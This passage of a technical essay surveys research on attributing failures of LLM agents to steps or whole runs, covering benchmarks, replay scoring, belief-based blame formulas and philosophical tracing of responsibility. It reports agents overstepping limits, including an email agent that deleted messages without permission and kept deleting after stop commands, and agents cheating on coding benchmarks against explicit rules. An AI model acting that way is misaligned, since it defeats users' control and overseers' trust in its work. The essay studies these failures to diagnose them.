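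When an agent fails by not acting, a single step number leaves out most of what an engineer needs. A more useful label would specify the missing action, the first and last points at which it would have worked, and the standard that required it. For the agent that handed over the reservation, the missing action is changing the booking, and the last chance to do that was just before the handover. An engineer could also test such a label by making the agent take the missing action and letting it continue.

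## Blaming one step or the whole run

Most of the methods described so far use step-level attribution, which means they return a step number even when the failure is spread over a long stretch of the run. Trajectory-level attribution assigns responsibility to something that shaped the whole run, such as the agent's plan, policy, instructions or tools. In the database example, the step-level cause would be the mistaken conclusion at step 2 or the deletion at step 4. The trajectory-level cause might be that the agent acts on its conclusions without checking them, or that the company let it delete production data without asking anyone.

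One good reason to blame a single step is that the policy, instructions and tools are usually the same in the runs that succeed. If the agent clears the right database nine times and the wrong one on the tenth, its policy made the tenth result possible, but the mistake at step 2 explains why that run went differently. An engineer can also test whether a step was to blame by changing it and replaying the run. The claim that the agent is careless is much harder to test, and someone could make it about almost any failed run.

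Blaming the whole run makes more sense when the agent would fail again even if one step were corrected. If it deletes every table whose name ends in "_old", correcting one deletion saves one table. Blaming one step also assumes that it did most of the damage, but 30 of the 47 coding failures that Shen and colleagues measured were gradual. Teams of agents can fail without any obviously bad step. If two agents each assume that the other will check a result, nobody checks it. Huo and colleagues cite MAST, a study of more than 1,600 runs, for the finding that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

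Blaming one step and blaming the whole run can both be correct for the same failure. Someone explaining a single failed run will mostly want to know which step to blame, while someone with fifty failed runs will want to know what the runs have in common.

### The Who&When task

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made step-level attribution a standard task. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions that need web searches, files or code. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled the team and the run had at most 10 steps. The other 58 came from a hand-built team of five agents, whose runs could exceed 100 steps.

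The task is to find the "decisive error". Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one is the answer. (It need not be the decisive step as measured by value drops.)

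This definition assumes an ideal continuation, in which the later actions are also correct. If the agent does everything right from step $t$ on, it succeeds unless the task was already impossible. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes the earliest-step rule pick the agent's first mistake, even if the agent corrected it two steps later and failed for some other reason.

The annotators evidently used a narrower idea, since they had to choose the most serious mistakes, the ones that led directly to the failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subtle and even subjective. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours on the labels. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed these until they agreed, so the benchmark has one answer per run.

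The first results were poor. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It was better at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it was still right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest runs, its accuracy was close to zero.

Answers that were unreliable for single runs were still useful when combined across many runs. In the hand-built team, the annotators blamed the web-browsing agent most often, and so did all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried. An engineer could have used these methods to decide which agent to work on first, even though most of the step numbers they gave were wrong. However, this was only one team, and methods that share a bias would also agree.

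### Which of several steps to name

Later researchers have mostly kept the task but haven't all looked for the same step. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. It contrasts this with AgentDebug, which looks for mistakes that set off a chain of distorted reasoning, and TRAIL, which lists every error in the run. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the step after which nobody could complete the task. Wang and colleagues traced failures to the point where the run's state first went wrong.

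The database example shows how far these rules can diverge. The table gives the step that each rule picks if the configuration file was correct, and if a careless employee had labelled the production database "test":

| Rule | File correct | File mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction would save the data | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| Step after which nothing could save the data | Step 4 | Step 4 |
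| Step where the false information entered the run | Step 2 | Step 1 |

If the file was mislabelled, the agent read it correctly at step 2, and its first mistake was turning off the backups at step 3 without checking anything else. The false information entered the run at step 1, when the agent opened the file, although opening it was not a mistake. The three rules now pick three different steps.

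The second rule also depends on what we mean by recovery. If we mean restoring the data after the deletion, then step 3 is what stopped the company from recovering.

Each rule suits a different purpose. The earliest mistake is a good place to cut a run that will become training data, because everything after it builds on the error. The other two rules lead to the repairs discussed earlier, a confirmation before the deletion and a corrected configuration file. A benchmark that accepts only one of these steps as the answer will mark the others wrong, even though all three answers may describe the run accurately.

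The rule a method uses to pick a step can differ from the rule used to grade it. Oh and colleagues define their target as the earliest critical error, but their method picks the step where its score falls most steeply. If the agent makes a small error at step 5 and a disastrous one at step 20, the method could correctly find the more damaging error and still be marked wrong.

### Results in 2026

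Agreement with the Who&When labels has improved a lot since 2025. *DeFA* has a language model map which steps use work or information from earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each got its information and what relied on it, and chooses among the suspicious steps. With GLM-5.2, this method found the labelled step in 52.7% of the runs, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods using the same model.

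The consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself, which is a difficulty for any method. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent its later steps on conspicuous, failed attempts to recover. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* presents SOAP, a method that tries to correct for this. SOAP feeds the run to an open model and gives each step an error score, which is high if the model's internal representation of the step fits poorly with patterns common in other failed runs. It then uses the model's attention, which measures how much each step draws on earlier ones, to pass part of a late step's score back to the steps it relied on. With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short runs and 34.5% of the hand-built team's runs. It needed no step labels to build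 its reference patterns, though the researchers used some to choose its settings.

Methods score much higher on runs in which researchers planted the error. Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, creates failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step so that it errs there. *DeFA* was 80.3% accurate on 300 of these runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple model to rank a run's steps by the words and word fragments in them. The model found 90.9% of the planted errors but only 27.1% of the labelled errors in TraceElephant, a benchmark of 218 natural failures. Part of the gap is due to length, since the planted runs average about 6 entries and the natural ones about 27.

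Length alone makes it hard to find the step where a run went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which people labelled the earliest decisive error. Half of these errors came at least 48 steps before the end of the run, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed the error. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the labelled step 13.2% of the time. The paper's own method, which organises the candidate steps and the instructions that agents hand to one another before asking for a verdict, raised this to 24.1%. It named the right role in 51.1% of runs, but the exact step matters most for a step-level report, and the method still missed it about three times in four.

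Even agreement with a label is only indirect evidence, because when Shen and colleagues restarted runs, they often found no drop in the chance of success at the labelled steps.

### How models find the labelled step

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked whether a model needs to understand a run to find its labelled step. In one planted failure, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step showed that the book wasn't there. A reader would normally have to compare the two steps to see the mistake. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that counts the words in one step at a time. Given only each step's reasoning, it found the planted error in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, which plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, reading complete runs, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

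The classifier may have picked up traces of the instruction that caused the error, or the agents may have stated their mistakes so plainly that one step was enough. Xu and Gao say their tests can't separate these explanations. Either way, a high score on these runs doesn't show that a model compared the steps.

They found a clearer artefact in where the reasoning stops. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the log contains no reasoning after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Two small models they trained on the labels reached 99.7% to 100% accuracy. They then filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 or 99 points, depending on the training run, and the larger model's fell by 31 or 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained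 on these labels, lost 4 and 9 points. The trained models had mostly learned a side effect of how the benchmark was made, and would be of little use on real failures.

Overall scores can also mislead without any such artefact. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, a classifier that sees one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 are each right on 82 of 163 runs. The classifier does better on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 does better on natural failures (54.5% against 20.0%). They tie only because about two thirds of the runs contain planted errors. Many of the natural failures also come from a different kind of task, which may account for some of the difference.

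In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of seven small open models at the end of every step as they processed Who&When runs. For each model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the labelled step from that activity. The probe beat every way of prompting the same model, on both short and long runs. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

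They conclude that the models have information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. To use it, they identified attention heads (small components of the model) that tended to focus on the labelled step, and others that strongly affected the answer. They then added a signal to the second group to push the answer towards the step that most of the first group focused on. This "grafting" also beat prompting for every model, raising the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on short runs from 23.8% to 38.1%.

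The results show that the models' activations contain information about which step caused the failure, but it is less clear that the models can use it to identify that step. The probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted models didn't, so the comparison favours the probe. Given Xu and Gao's audit, it would help to test a word-counting classifier trained on the same labels. Grafting partly addresses this concern because the model itself produces the final answer, but the researchers also used labels to choose which heads to connect.

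The long-run test sets were also small. One run is worth 3.57 percentage points, which implies 28 runs. On these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3%, the best result from asking a large model directly, while the best probe of a small model scored 28.6%.

### Scoring a diagnosis by what it repairs

Canale and Soulis (2026) use no labels in *ReplayRCA*. They give a model the complete log of a failed run and ask it for one step and one replacement action. They then replay the run from that step with the replacement and let the original agent continue from there five separate times. The diagnosing model can't send the agent any advice, so it can help only through the action and what the agent sees as a result.

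An agent may also succeed on a second try without help. The researchers therefore run a placebo, replaying the agent's own action $a_t$ at the same step and letting it continue five more times. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds, the score for replacing $a_t$ with $a'$ is

$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t).$$

As a placebo, the researchers replayed the agent's own action at a random step, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this baseline, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have looked fairly useful.

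The study tested 13 models on 62 failures from a simulated online shop, where agents handled tasks such as refunds and product recalls. The top scorer, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The smallest gain was 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't support a ranking.

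One run shows why a single label would have been too strict, since corrections at two different steps helped the agent succeed. The agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries, but the email it sent at step 43 was missing something the task required. When nine models replaced the email, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one for the placebo. Two other models chose step 34 and made the agent look up a particular order, after which it succeeded three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo. Another model changed the refund at step 42, one step before the email, and the agent failed all five times, although it succeeded three times when it repeated its own refund.

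Canale and Soulis state that an effective repair need not fix the root cause. If an agent fails to read the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can work. Their score therefore identifies what to repair but not which step was at fault.

The study also bears on whether to blame one step or the whole run. The researchers selected failures that the agents tended to repeat. Each agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task, and replaying its own action at an early point had led to success at most 20% of the time. These failures look like faults of the policy, yet one well-chosen action often rescued the run. That repair leaves the policy unchanged, so it does not help the next customer. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair that worked even once, perhaps because these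 runs contained several independent mistakes.

Explaining a failure afterwards may also be easier than stopping it. In a second test, models monitored runs in progress and could replace one action before it took effect, without being told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when diagnosing finished runs but 30.6 when monitoring the same runs live. The other three models given both tests showed no significant difference.

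All of these runs come from one simulated environment, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. The method should also work in other settings where engineers can restore the state exactly, but they can't do that once an agent has emailed a real customer.

### Reports with more than one answer

The simplest alternative to a single label is to accept several steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks models to identify every step that contributed to a failure and to give the reason for each one and what the agent should have done instead. This format suits omissions because it has a place for the missing action. Who&When Pro also accepts more than one answer for some runs. Duan and colleagues mention a method that returns a calibrated region of the run instead of one step, with a wider region indicating greater uncertainty.

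A method that returns longer lists can gain credit by blaming everyone. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that always names every agent. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the rule 49.2% on a common measure that gives partial credit. When they counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule 1.5%. Any scoring method for lists of steps needs to penalise false accusations in a similar way.

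A dependency graph like the one in *DeFA* keeps information that a list loses. For the database example, it would show that turning off the backups and deleting the data both relied on the conclusion at step 2, and that the permanent loss required both. Readers could then apply whichever rule suited their purpose. However, a language model infers many of the connections from the log, and a mistaken connection looks as convincing as a correct one. Replays could test the important connections.

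*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that combines both levels of attribution. It handles customer service for a food-delivery company in seven regions. When an inspection confirms that a conversation went wrong, an external model first decides whether the fault lay with the agent's model or with its written instructions, a tool, or the harness (the software that runs the agent). People repair faults outside the model directly. If the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, works out a better one, and trains the model on it. The system judges each decision by the company policy in force at the time, so a later policy change doesn't turn a correct decision into an error.

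After five rounds of this, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model to be replaced. The drop is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it doesn't measure how accurate the attributions were, because the rate would probably also have fallen if some of them had been wrong.

Asking first whether the model was at fault prevents training from penalizing correct decisions. If a broken tool wrongly reports that a customer has already received a refund, and the agent declines to pay a second one, the conversation ends badly but the agent's decision was right. A method that has to blame one of the agent's steps would probably blame that decision, and training on the result would teach the model to ignore its tools.

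Sometimes the evidence doesn't even show whether the model or its tools were at fault, or no single correction rescues the run. It would then be better to record that the failure had several causes, or an unknown one, and to keep the run out of the training data. An engineer can return to it later, perhaps with more replays or a fuller log, whereas nobody would have a reason to recheck a run that had been confidently blamed on the wrong step.

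## What the agent could have known at each step

To judge a decision, we need to compare the agent's options using what it could have known when it chose, not what we learned afterwards. The agent that declined a refund because a broken tool wrongly reported that one had already been issued made a good decision with a bad outcome. An agent that deletes a table without checking its contents makes an equally bad decision whether or not the table turns out to be empty.

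### A manual that may be out of date

Suppose an agent has to update a company's server by following a manual, and 5% of such manuals are out of date. At step 2 it could compare the manual with the current documentation, at a loss of 1, and get the right instructions if the two differ. It doesn't. By step 8 the documentation is offline, so the agent can only follow the manual, with a loss of 100 if the manual is out of date, or abandon the update, with a loss of 20. It follows the manual, which is out of date, and breaks the server.

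At step 2, trusting the manual had an expected loss of $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ and checking it had a loss of only 1, so the agent was at fault for not checking. At step 8, following the manual still had an expected loss of 5, but the only alternative had a loss of 20, so following it was reasonable given what the agent believed. Step 8 broke the server, and both steps pass the but-for test, but the agent's only mistake was not checking at step 2. That would have been just as much of a mistake if the manual had been current and nothing had gone wrong.

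If only 0.5% of manuals are out of date, trusting the manual has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from checking. The agent is right not to check, and no step is at fault if the server breaks. Over 1,000 runs, the agent would lose about 500 to outdated manuals, but it would lose 1,000 by checking every time. An engineer who reads only the five or so failed runs, however, will see in each one that a check would have prevented a loss of 100 for a loss of 1.

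### How beliefs should change during a run

The agent's belief state is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. After each action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$, an ideal agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(s') = \frac{\Pr(o_t \mid s', a_t)\,\sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_{t-1}(s)}{\Pr(o_t \mid b_{t-1}, a_t)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. We then multiply each probability by how likely the observation would be in that state, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

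Suppose that at step 7 the server prints a warning about an unknown setting. This warning appears 95% of the time if the manual is out of date and 5% of the time if it is current. The agent's belief that the manual is out of date should rise from 5% to

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} = 50\%.$$

Following the manual now has an expected loss of 50, while abandoning the update loses 20, so the agent should abandon it. If it carries on, step 8 is a fault. Failing to check at step 2 is still a fault, because even an agent that planned to stop at a warning would lose 2.15 on average without the check.

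Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, split the expected regret of an action into a part due to acting against one's beliefs and a part due to missing information. If $V(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_b$ is the average over the agent's beliefs, the two parts are

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[V(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_b[V(s,a)], \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[\max_{a'} V(s,a')\bigr] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[V(s,a')].$$

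$R$ is the belief-action gap, which is how much worse the action was than the best one given the agent's beliefs. $I$ is how much the agent would have gained, on average, by learning the true state before choosing. For following the manual at step 8, they are:

| | Expected regret | Belief-action gap $R$ | Value of information $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning (5% belief) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| After the warning (50% belief) | 40 | 30 | 10 |

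Okcu and colleagues estimated both parts for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, over 3,194 moves in a small grid world with a key and a locked door. They read the model's beliefs from its internal activity and inferred its values from its choices. When the model reasoned before moving, its moves fitted its beliefs better ($R$ fell from 0.467 to 0.268), but its beliefs were less certain ($I$ rose from 0.214 to 0.314). These estimates are rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of moves in a held-out test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

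### Two measures of blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, described earlier as expected responsibility, has a simple formula. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of situations the agent considers possible before it acts, each consisting of a causal model $M$ and a setting $u$ of the background facts. The degree of blame for setting $X$ to $x$, given an outcome $\varphi$, is

$$db = \sum_{(M,u) \in \mathcal{K}} \Pr(M,u)\; dr\bigl((M_{X \leftarrow x},u),\, X{=}x,\, \varphi\bigr),$$

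where $dr$ is the degree of responsibility once the agent has acted. Blame and responsibility can come apart completely. A marksman who is certain that he has the only live bullet, but actually fires a blank, has blame 1 and responsibility 0.

In the manual example without the warning, failing to check and following the manual each have responsibility 1 if the manual is out of date and 0 if it isn't. Both steps therefore have a degree of blame of 0.05, so this measure can't show that only one of them was a mistake. It leaves out the downsides of the agent's alternatives.

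Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include that cost. They first ask how much more likely the outcome is after action $a$ than after an alternative $a'$:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \mid \text{do } a) - \Pr(\varphi \mid \text{do } a')\bigr).$$

They then reduce this if the alternative would have cost more, and take the largest result over all the alternatives:

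$$db_N(a,\varphi) = \max_{a'}\ \delta_{a,a',\varphi}\ \frac{N - \max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action, and $N$ is a number larger than any of these costs. A larger $N$ makes cost matter less. Without this adjustment, someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying himself would be fully blameworthy for the stranger's death.

With $N=25$, failing to check has blameworthiness $0.05 \times 24/25 = 0.048$, and following the manual has $0.05 \times 5/25 = 0.01$. The measure now ranks the two steps correctly. But with $N=1{,}000$ the figures are 0.04995 and 0.049, so the size of the difference depends on $N$, which we have to choose.

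We can't tell from either measure whether anyone was at fault. If 0.5% of manuals are out of date, not checking still has a blameworthiness of 0.0048, although it was the right decision. The formula also leaves out the size of the harm. If 5% are out of date but a broken server costs only 10, not checking is again the right decision, yet its blameworthiness stays at 0.048 for the same $N$. To decide whether a step was a fault, we have to compare the expected loss with the cost of avoiding it. We can then use blameworthiness to compare the faults.

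Judging steps separately can also make blame disappear. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. One fisherman's restraint would hardly help, so each has low blameworthiness, but as a group they could have saved the fish. Similarly, an agent that expects to enter the wrong amount in a payment form has low blameworthiness for also entering the wrong account number, since the correct account number wouldn't save the payment. For such runs, we should also judge the whole course of action, treating the agent's steps as a group, like the fishermen.

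### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once we know it happened. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of biased wording in news, distinguishes it from legitimate retrospective analysis, which acknowledges the uncertainty at the time. After a failure, we can fairly report that the agent failed to make a worthwhile check, but not that it should have known the manual was out of date, because it had good reason to think the manual was probably current.

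Chockler and Halpern note that a doctor whose patient has died will probably have a higher degree of blame relative to what she believes afterwards than relative to what she believed before. If we apply their formula using what we know after the server breaks, the probability that the manual was out of date is 1, and the blame for trusting it rises from 0.05 to 1.

Hindsight usually distorts judgments of early steps the most, because the agent has seen the least when it takes them. Suppose the evidence at step 3 gives an 80% chance that a bug is in a program's parser and a 20% chance it is in the cache. The agent starts with the parser, but the bug is in the cache, and the agent runs out of steps before finding it. Step 3 looks like the mistake to anyone who knows where the bug was. But if the agent had read the whole parser by step 40, found nothing wrong, and kept searching there, step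 40 was the worse decision.

Replays don't remove this problem, because they restore the real environment, including the bug in the cache. The agent's measured chance of success can therefore fall sharply at step 3 even though it made the best guess available. Likewise, the sharp drop in the Matplotlib run shows how much the agent's decision lowered its chance of success, but not whether the decision was unreasonable. Finding out would require testing the same decision in other versions of the task that looked the same to the agent at that point, including ones where its guess was right. Training can also separate hindsight from what the agent knew. *CARE*, for example, shows the diagnosis to the teacher model but not to the student.

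### Which beliefs to use

The formulas work with any probabilities, so we have to decide whose to use. The earlier example of a doctor and a drug showed that what someone should have believed can matter more than what they did believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of a driver who has had several beers and sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely. Chockler and Halpern report that different legal theories have used what the agent believed, what it should have believed, and what it believed afterwards.

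Suppose our agent was overconfident and thought there was only a 0.1% chance that the manual was out of date. The standard we choose then determines which steps we blame:

| Standard | Chance that the manual is out of date | Failing to check at step 2 | Following it at step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent believed | 0.1% | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| What its evidence supported | 5% | Fault | Reasonable |
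| What a competent agent would have found out | 100% | Fault | Fault |

The agent's beliefs help with diagnosis because they show whether it misjudged the risk or acted against its own judgement. But they are a poor standard for assigning fault, since an agent that never doubted anything would rarely be to blame. Judging the agent by the evidence it had avoids this problem, but it could still escape blame by not looking for evidence.

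That is the case for asking what a competent agent would have found out. The difficulty is that a competent agent would have made the check at step 2 and known for certain by step 8. If we judge step 8 by that knowledge, we count the same omission twice. I think it's better to judge each step by the evidence the agent had and whatever it could still have found out at a reasonable cost. The failure to check then counts once, at step 2. If the manual had an expiry date on its cover that the agent could still read at step 8, ignoring it would be a new fault. (Blaming an agent for its ignorance moves the fault to an earlier choice, which may itself have been due to ignorance.)

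Hindsight can also bias this standard, because it's easy to say that a competent agent would have looked in the place that turned out to matter. A fairer test is whether the check would have been worth the effort across all the runs where the agent had the same evidence, including those that succeeded.

*TRAJDEBUG* uses a strict version of the evidence standard. It counts an error only if it can quote both the agent's wrong claim or action and what that claim or action contradicts, such as an instruction, an earlier tool output or another part of the same step. If the agent acted reasonably and the environment responded abnormally, the method records an environment anomaly instead. This protects agents from blame for facts that emerged later. But a failure to check often contradicts nothing on record, so the rule could miss the fault at step 2 of our example.

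### Facts in the context that the agent doesn't use

A language model can have a fact in its context, the text it can currently see, and still act as if it didn't. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, studied how often this happens. They took 30 failed runs by a GPT-5-mini agent on each of two benchmarks and asked whether the information needed for the failed action was already in the context:

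| | AppWorld (everyday apps) | ALFWorld (household tasks in text) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| The information was there but the agent overlooked it | 10 | 20 |
| Other failures | 9 | 2 |

In one failure of the kind in the top row, a user asked the agent to delete a payment card from all their apps. The agent deleted it from one and assumed that no other app stored it. The samples are small, and a language model made the AppWorld judgements, but the results suggest both problems are common.

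A model sometimes overlooks a fact that it could have understood. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for the gap between knowing and doing: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the fact without connecting it to its choice of action. In three of the grid-world failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model walked into a wall after correctly answering, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models with factual questions about the situations in which they had to act, and defined the correct action using only information the models could see. The gap between knowing and doing was the main source of error for every strong system.

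If a model answers correctly when we ask about a fact, it seems fair to say that it knew the fact. If the model can't find the fact in a long context even when we ask, it arguably didn't believe the fact, but its evidence still supported it. Under the evidence standard, the model is at fault in both cases if it acts against the fact.

Even if an agent can't weigh every line of a long log before every action, it can search the log before doing something it can't undo. Jiang, Qian and colleagues found that agents are more likely to overlook facts that appeared many steps earlier or are buried in long tool outputs. In their method, a second agent rereads the run before each action that changes anything, makes read-only queries if facts are missing, and approves or rejects the action. Together with a prompt to explore more, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on the harder AppWorld tasks from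 42.0% to 62.6%, so the agents could have found much of what they had missed.

### Facts that have dropped out of the context

When a run gets too long for the model's context, the surrounding software usually replaces the history with a summary, a process called compaction. Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, told her agent to suggest emails to delete but added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Simon Willison quotes, she writes that the agent lost this instruction during compaction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent then tried to delete emails despite her repeated commands to stop. The lost instruction could excuse the first deletion, but not the ones after she told the agent to stop, assuming her commands reached the model.

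*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a simulated inbox. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Even with the instruction restated just after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Forgetting therefore explains most of the original deletions, but an agent can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context.

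If the summary drops an instruction, the later deletion may be reasonable given the evidence the agent has left, in which case the summary is at fault. If the agent's own model wrote the summary, we can treat it as one of the agent's steps and blame it, but if another model wrote it, the fault lies with the software around the agent. A summary can also add false evidence. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction, an agent can't distinguish a plan that the summariser made up from a fact that the environment established.

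Stronger models also lose instructions when summarizing, though some lose far fewer. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a programming task with three rules against cheating. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules out of three, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, although the prompt asked the models to include constraints that should persist. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what not to do or touch.

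A rule missing from an agent's context doesn't prove that forgetting caused the violation. In the runs that Salle and colleagues studied, cheating began before the first compaction, so the agent still had the rules when it started cheating. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary. Before excusing an agent because it forgot a rule, we need to check whether the rule was still in its context when the agent first broke it.

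An agent that has lost an instruction may still be able to tell that it is working from a summary. If so, it has evidence that something might be missing. Before deleting someone's email, it could ask the user or, if the software saved the full history, search it for restrictions. Either check would take little effort compared with the possible loss, so deleting the emails without checking would usually be a fault, even though the agent no longer had the instruction.

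## Responsibility traced back to an earlier choice

An agent that breaks an instruction because a summary left it out may not be at fault at that step. But if the agent wrote the summary carelessly, it may still be responsible for the result. Philosophers call this tracing, which means basing responsibility for a later act or outcome on an earlier choice that led to it. They developed the idea for people, and they mean moral responsibility, which makes someone open to praise or blame, rather than the degree to which an action caused an outcome.

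Their standard example is a drunk driver. In the version by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, from their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Max drinks until he is almost unaware of his surroundings, tries to drive home, and kills a child in a crosswalk. The argument for tracing has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
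2. When Max hit the child, he was too drunk to control what he was doing or to see where it might lead.
3. Max is responsible for the child's death.
4. So his responsibility must come from an earlier choice that he did control and whose results he could foresee, namely his choice to drink so much.

The argument works only if it doesn't specify when someone needs control and foresight. If Max needed them at the moment of the crash, the first two premises would imply he isn't responsible, which contradicts the third.

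Fischer and Ravizza say that people act from a "reasons-responsive mechanism" when the process behind their action can recognise reasons, including moral ones, and act on them. Their tracing principle concerns someone who acts from such a mechanism at one time and should know that this will or may lead to acting from an unresponsive one later. We can then hold that person responsible for the later act too. The principle explains why we treat Max differently from a driver whose iced tea someone had secretly spiked, a comparison that Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, uses. Both drivers are equally impaired, but only Max could have known that he would be. (Courts draw a similar line when they refuse to excuse people who got drunk voluntarily.)

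Premise 2 applies to fewer drivers than it seems to. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (Agule 2016) cites Douglas Husak's point that drinking often impairs reasoning but rarely destroys it. Most drunk drivers are therefore at least partly responsible for driving, even without tracing. The same is true of many mistakes by AI agents. At step 4 of the database example, the agent could still have listed the tables, so we can fault it directly for the deletion instead of tracing its responsibility to step 2.

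The person may also lack the foresight that step 4 requires. Agule notes that someone can foresee being too drunk to drive safely without foreseeing that they will try to drive. A guest who leaves her car at home, gets drunk and then takes a friend's car might have foreseen that she would be too drunk to drive safely, but not that she would try.

### Jeff the Jerk

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that foresight is missing in many cases where tracing seems to apply. In his best-known example, Jeff, a middle manager, has to lay off long-serving employees, and he does it rudely and without considering their feelings. At 15, Jeff had decided that girls preferred boys who behaved like jerks, so he trained himself to be one. Vargas expects us to agree that Jeff is responsible for how he treats the employees, that he can no longer help being a jerk, and that a 15-year-old couldn't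 have foreseen this outcome. If so, there is no suitable earlier choice to trace his responsibility back to. We would have to give up tracing, rethink the foresight requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, doubt that Jeff can't help it. People can control things they do unreflectively, and we normally assume that even a confirmed jerk could restrain himself. But their main reply is that the outcome can be described more generally. At 15, Jeff couldn't have foreseen that he would fire these people on this day, or perhaps that he would ever fire anyone, but he could have foreseen that he would treat *some* people badly because of his character. They think this is enough for him to be responsible, just as someone who gets drunk can be responsible for hurting people without having known whom he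 would hurt.

Vargas tells three other stories, and the same reply doesn't fit all of them:

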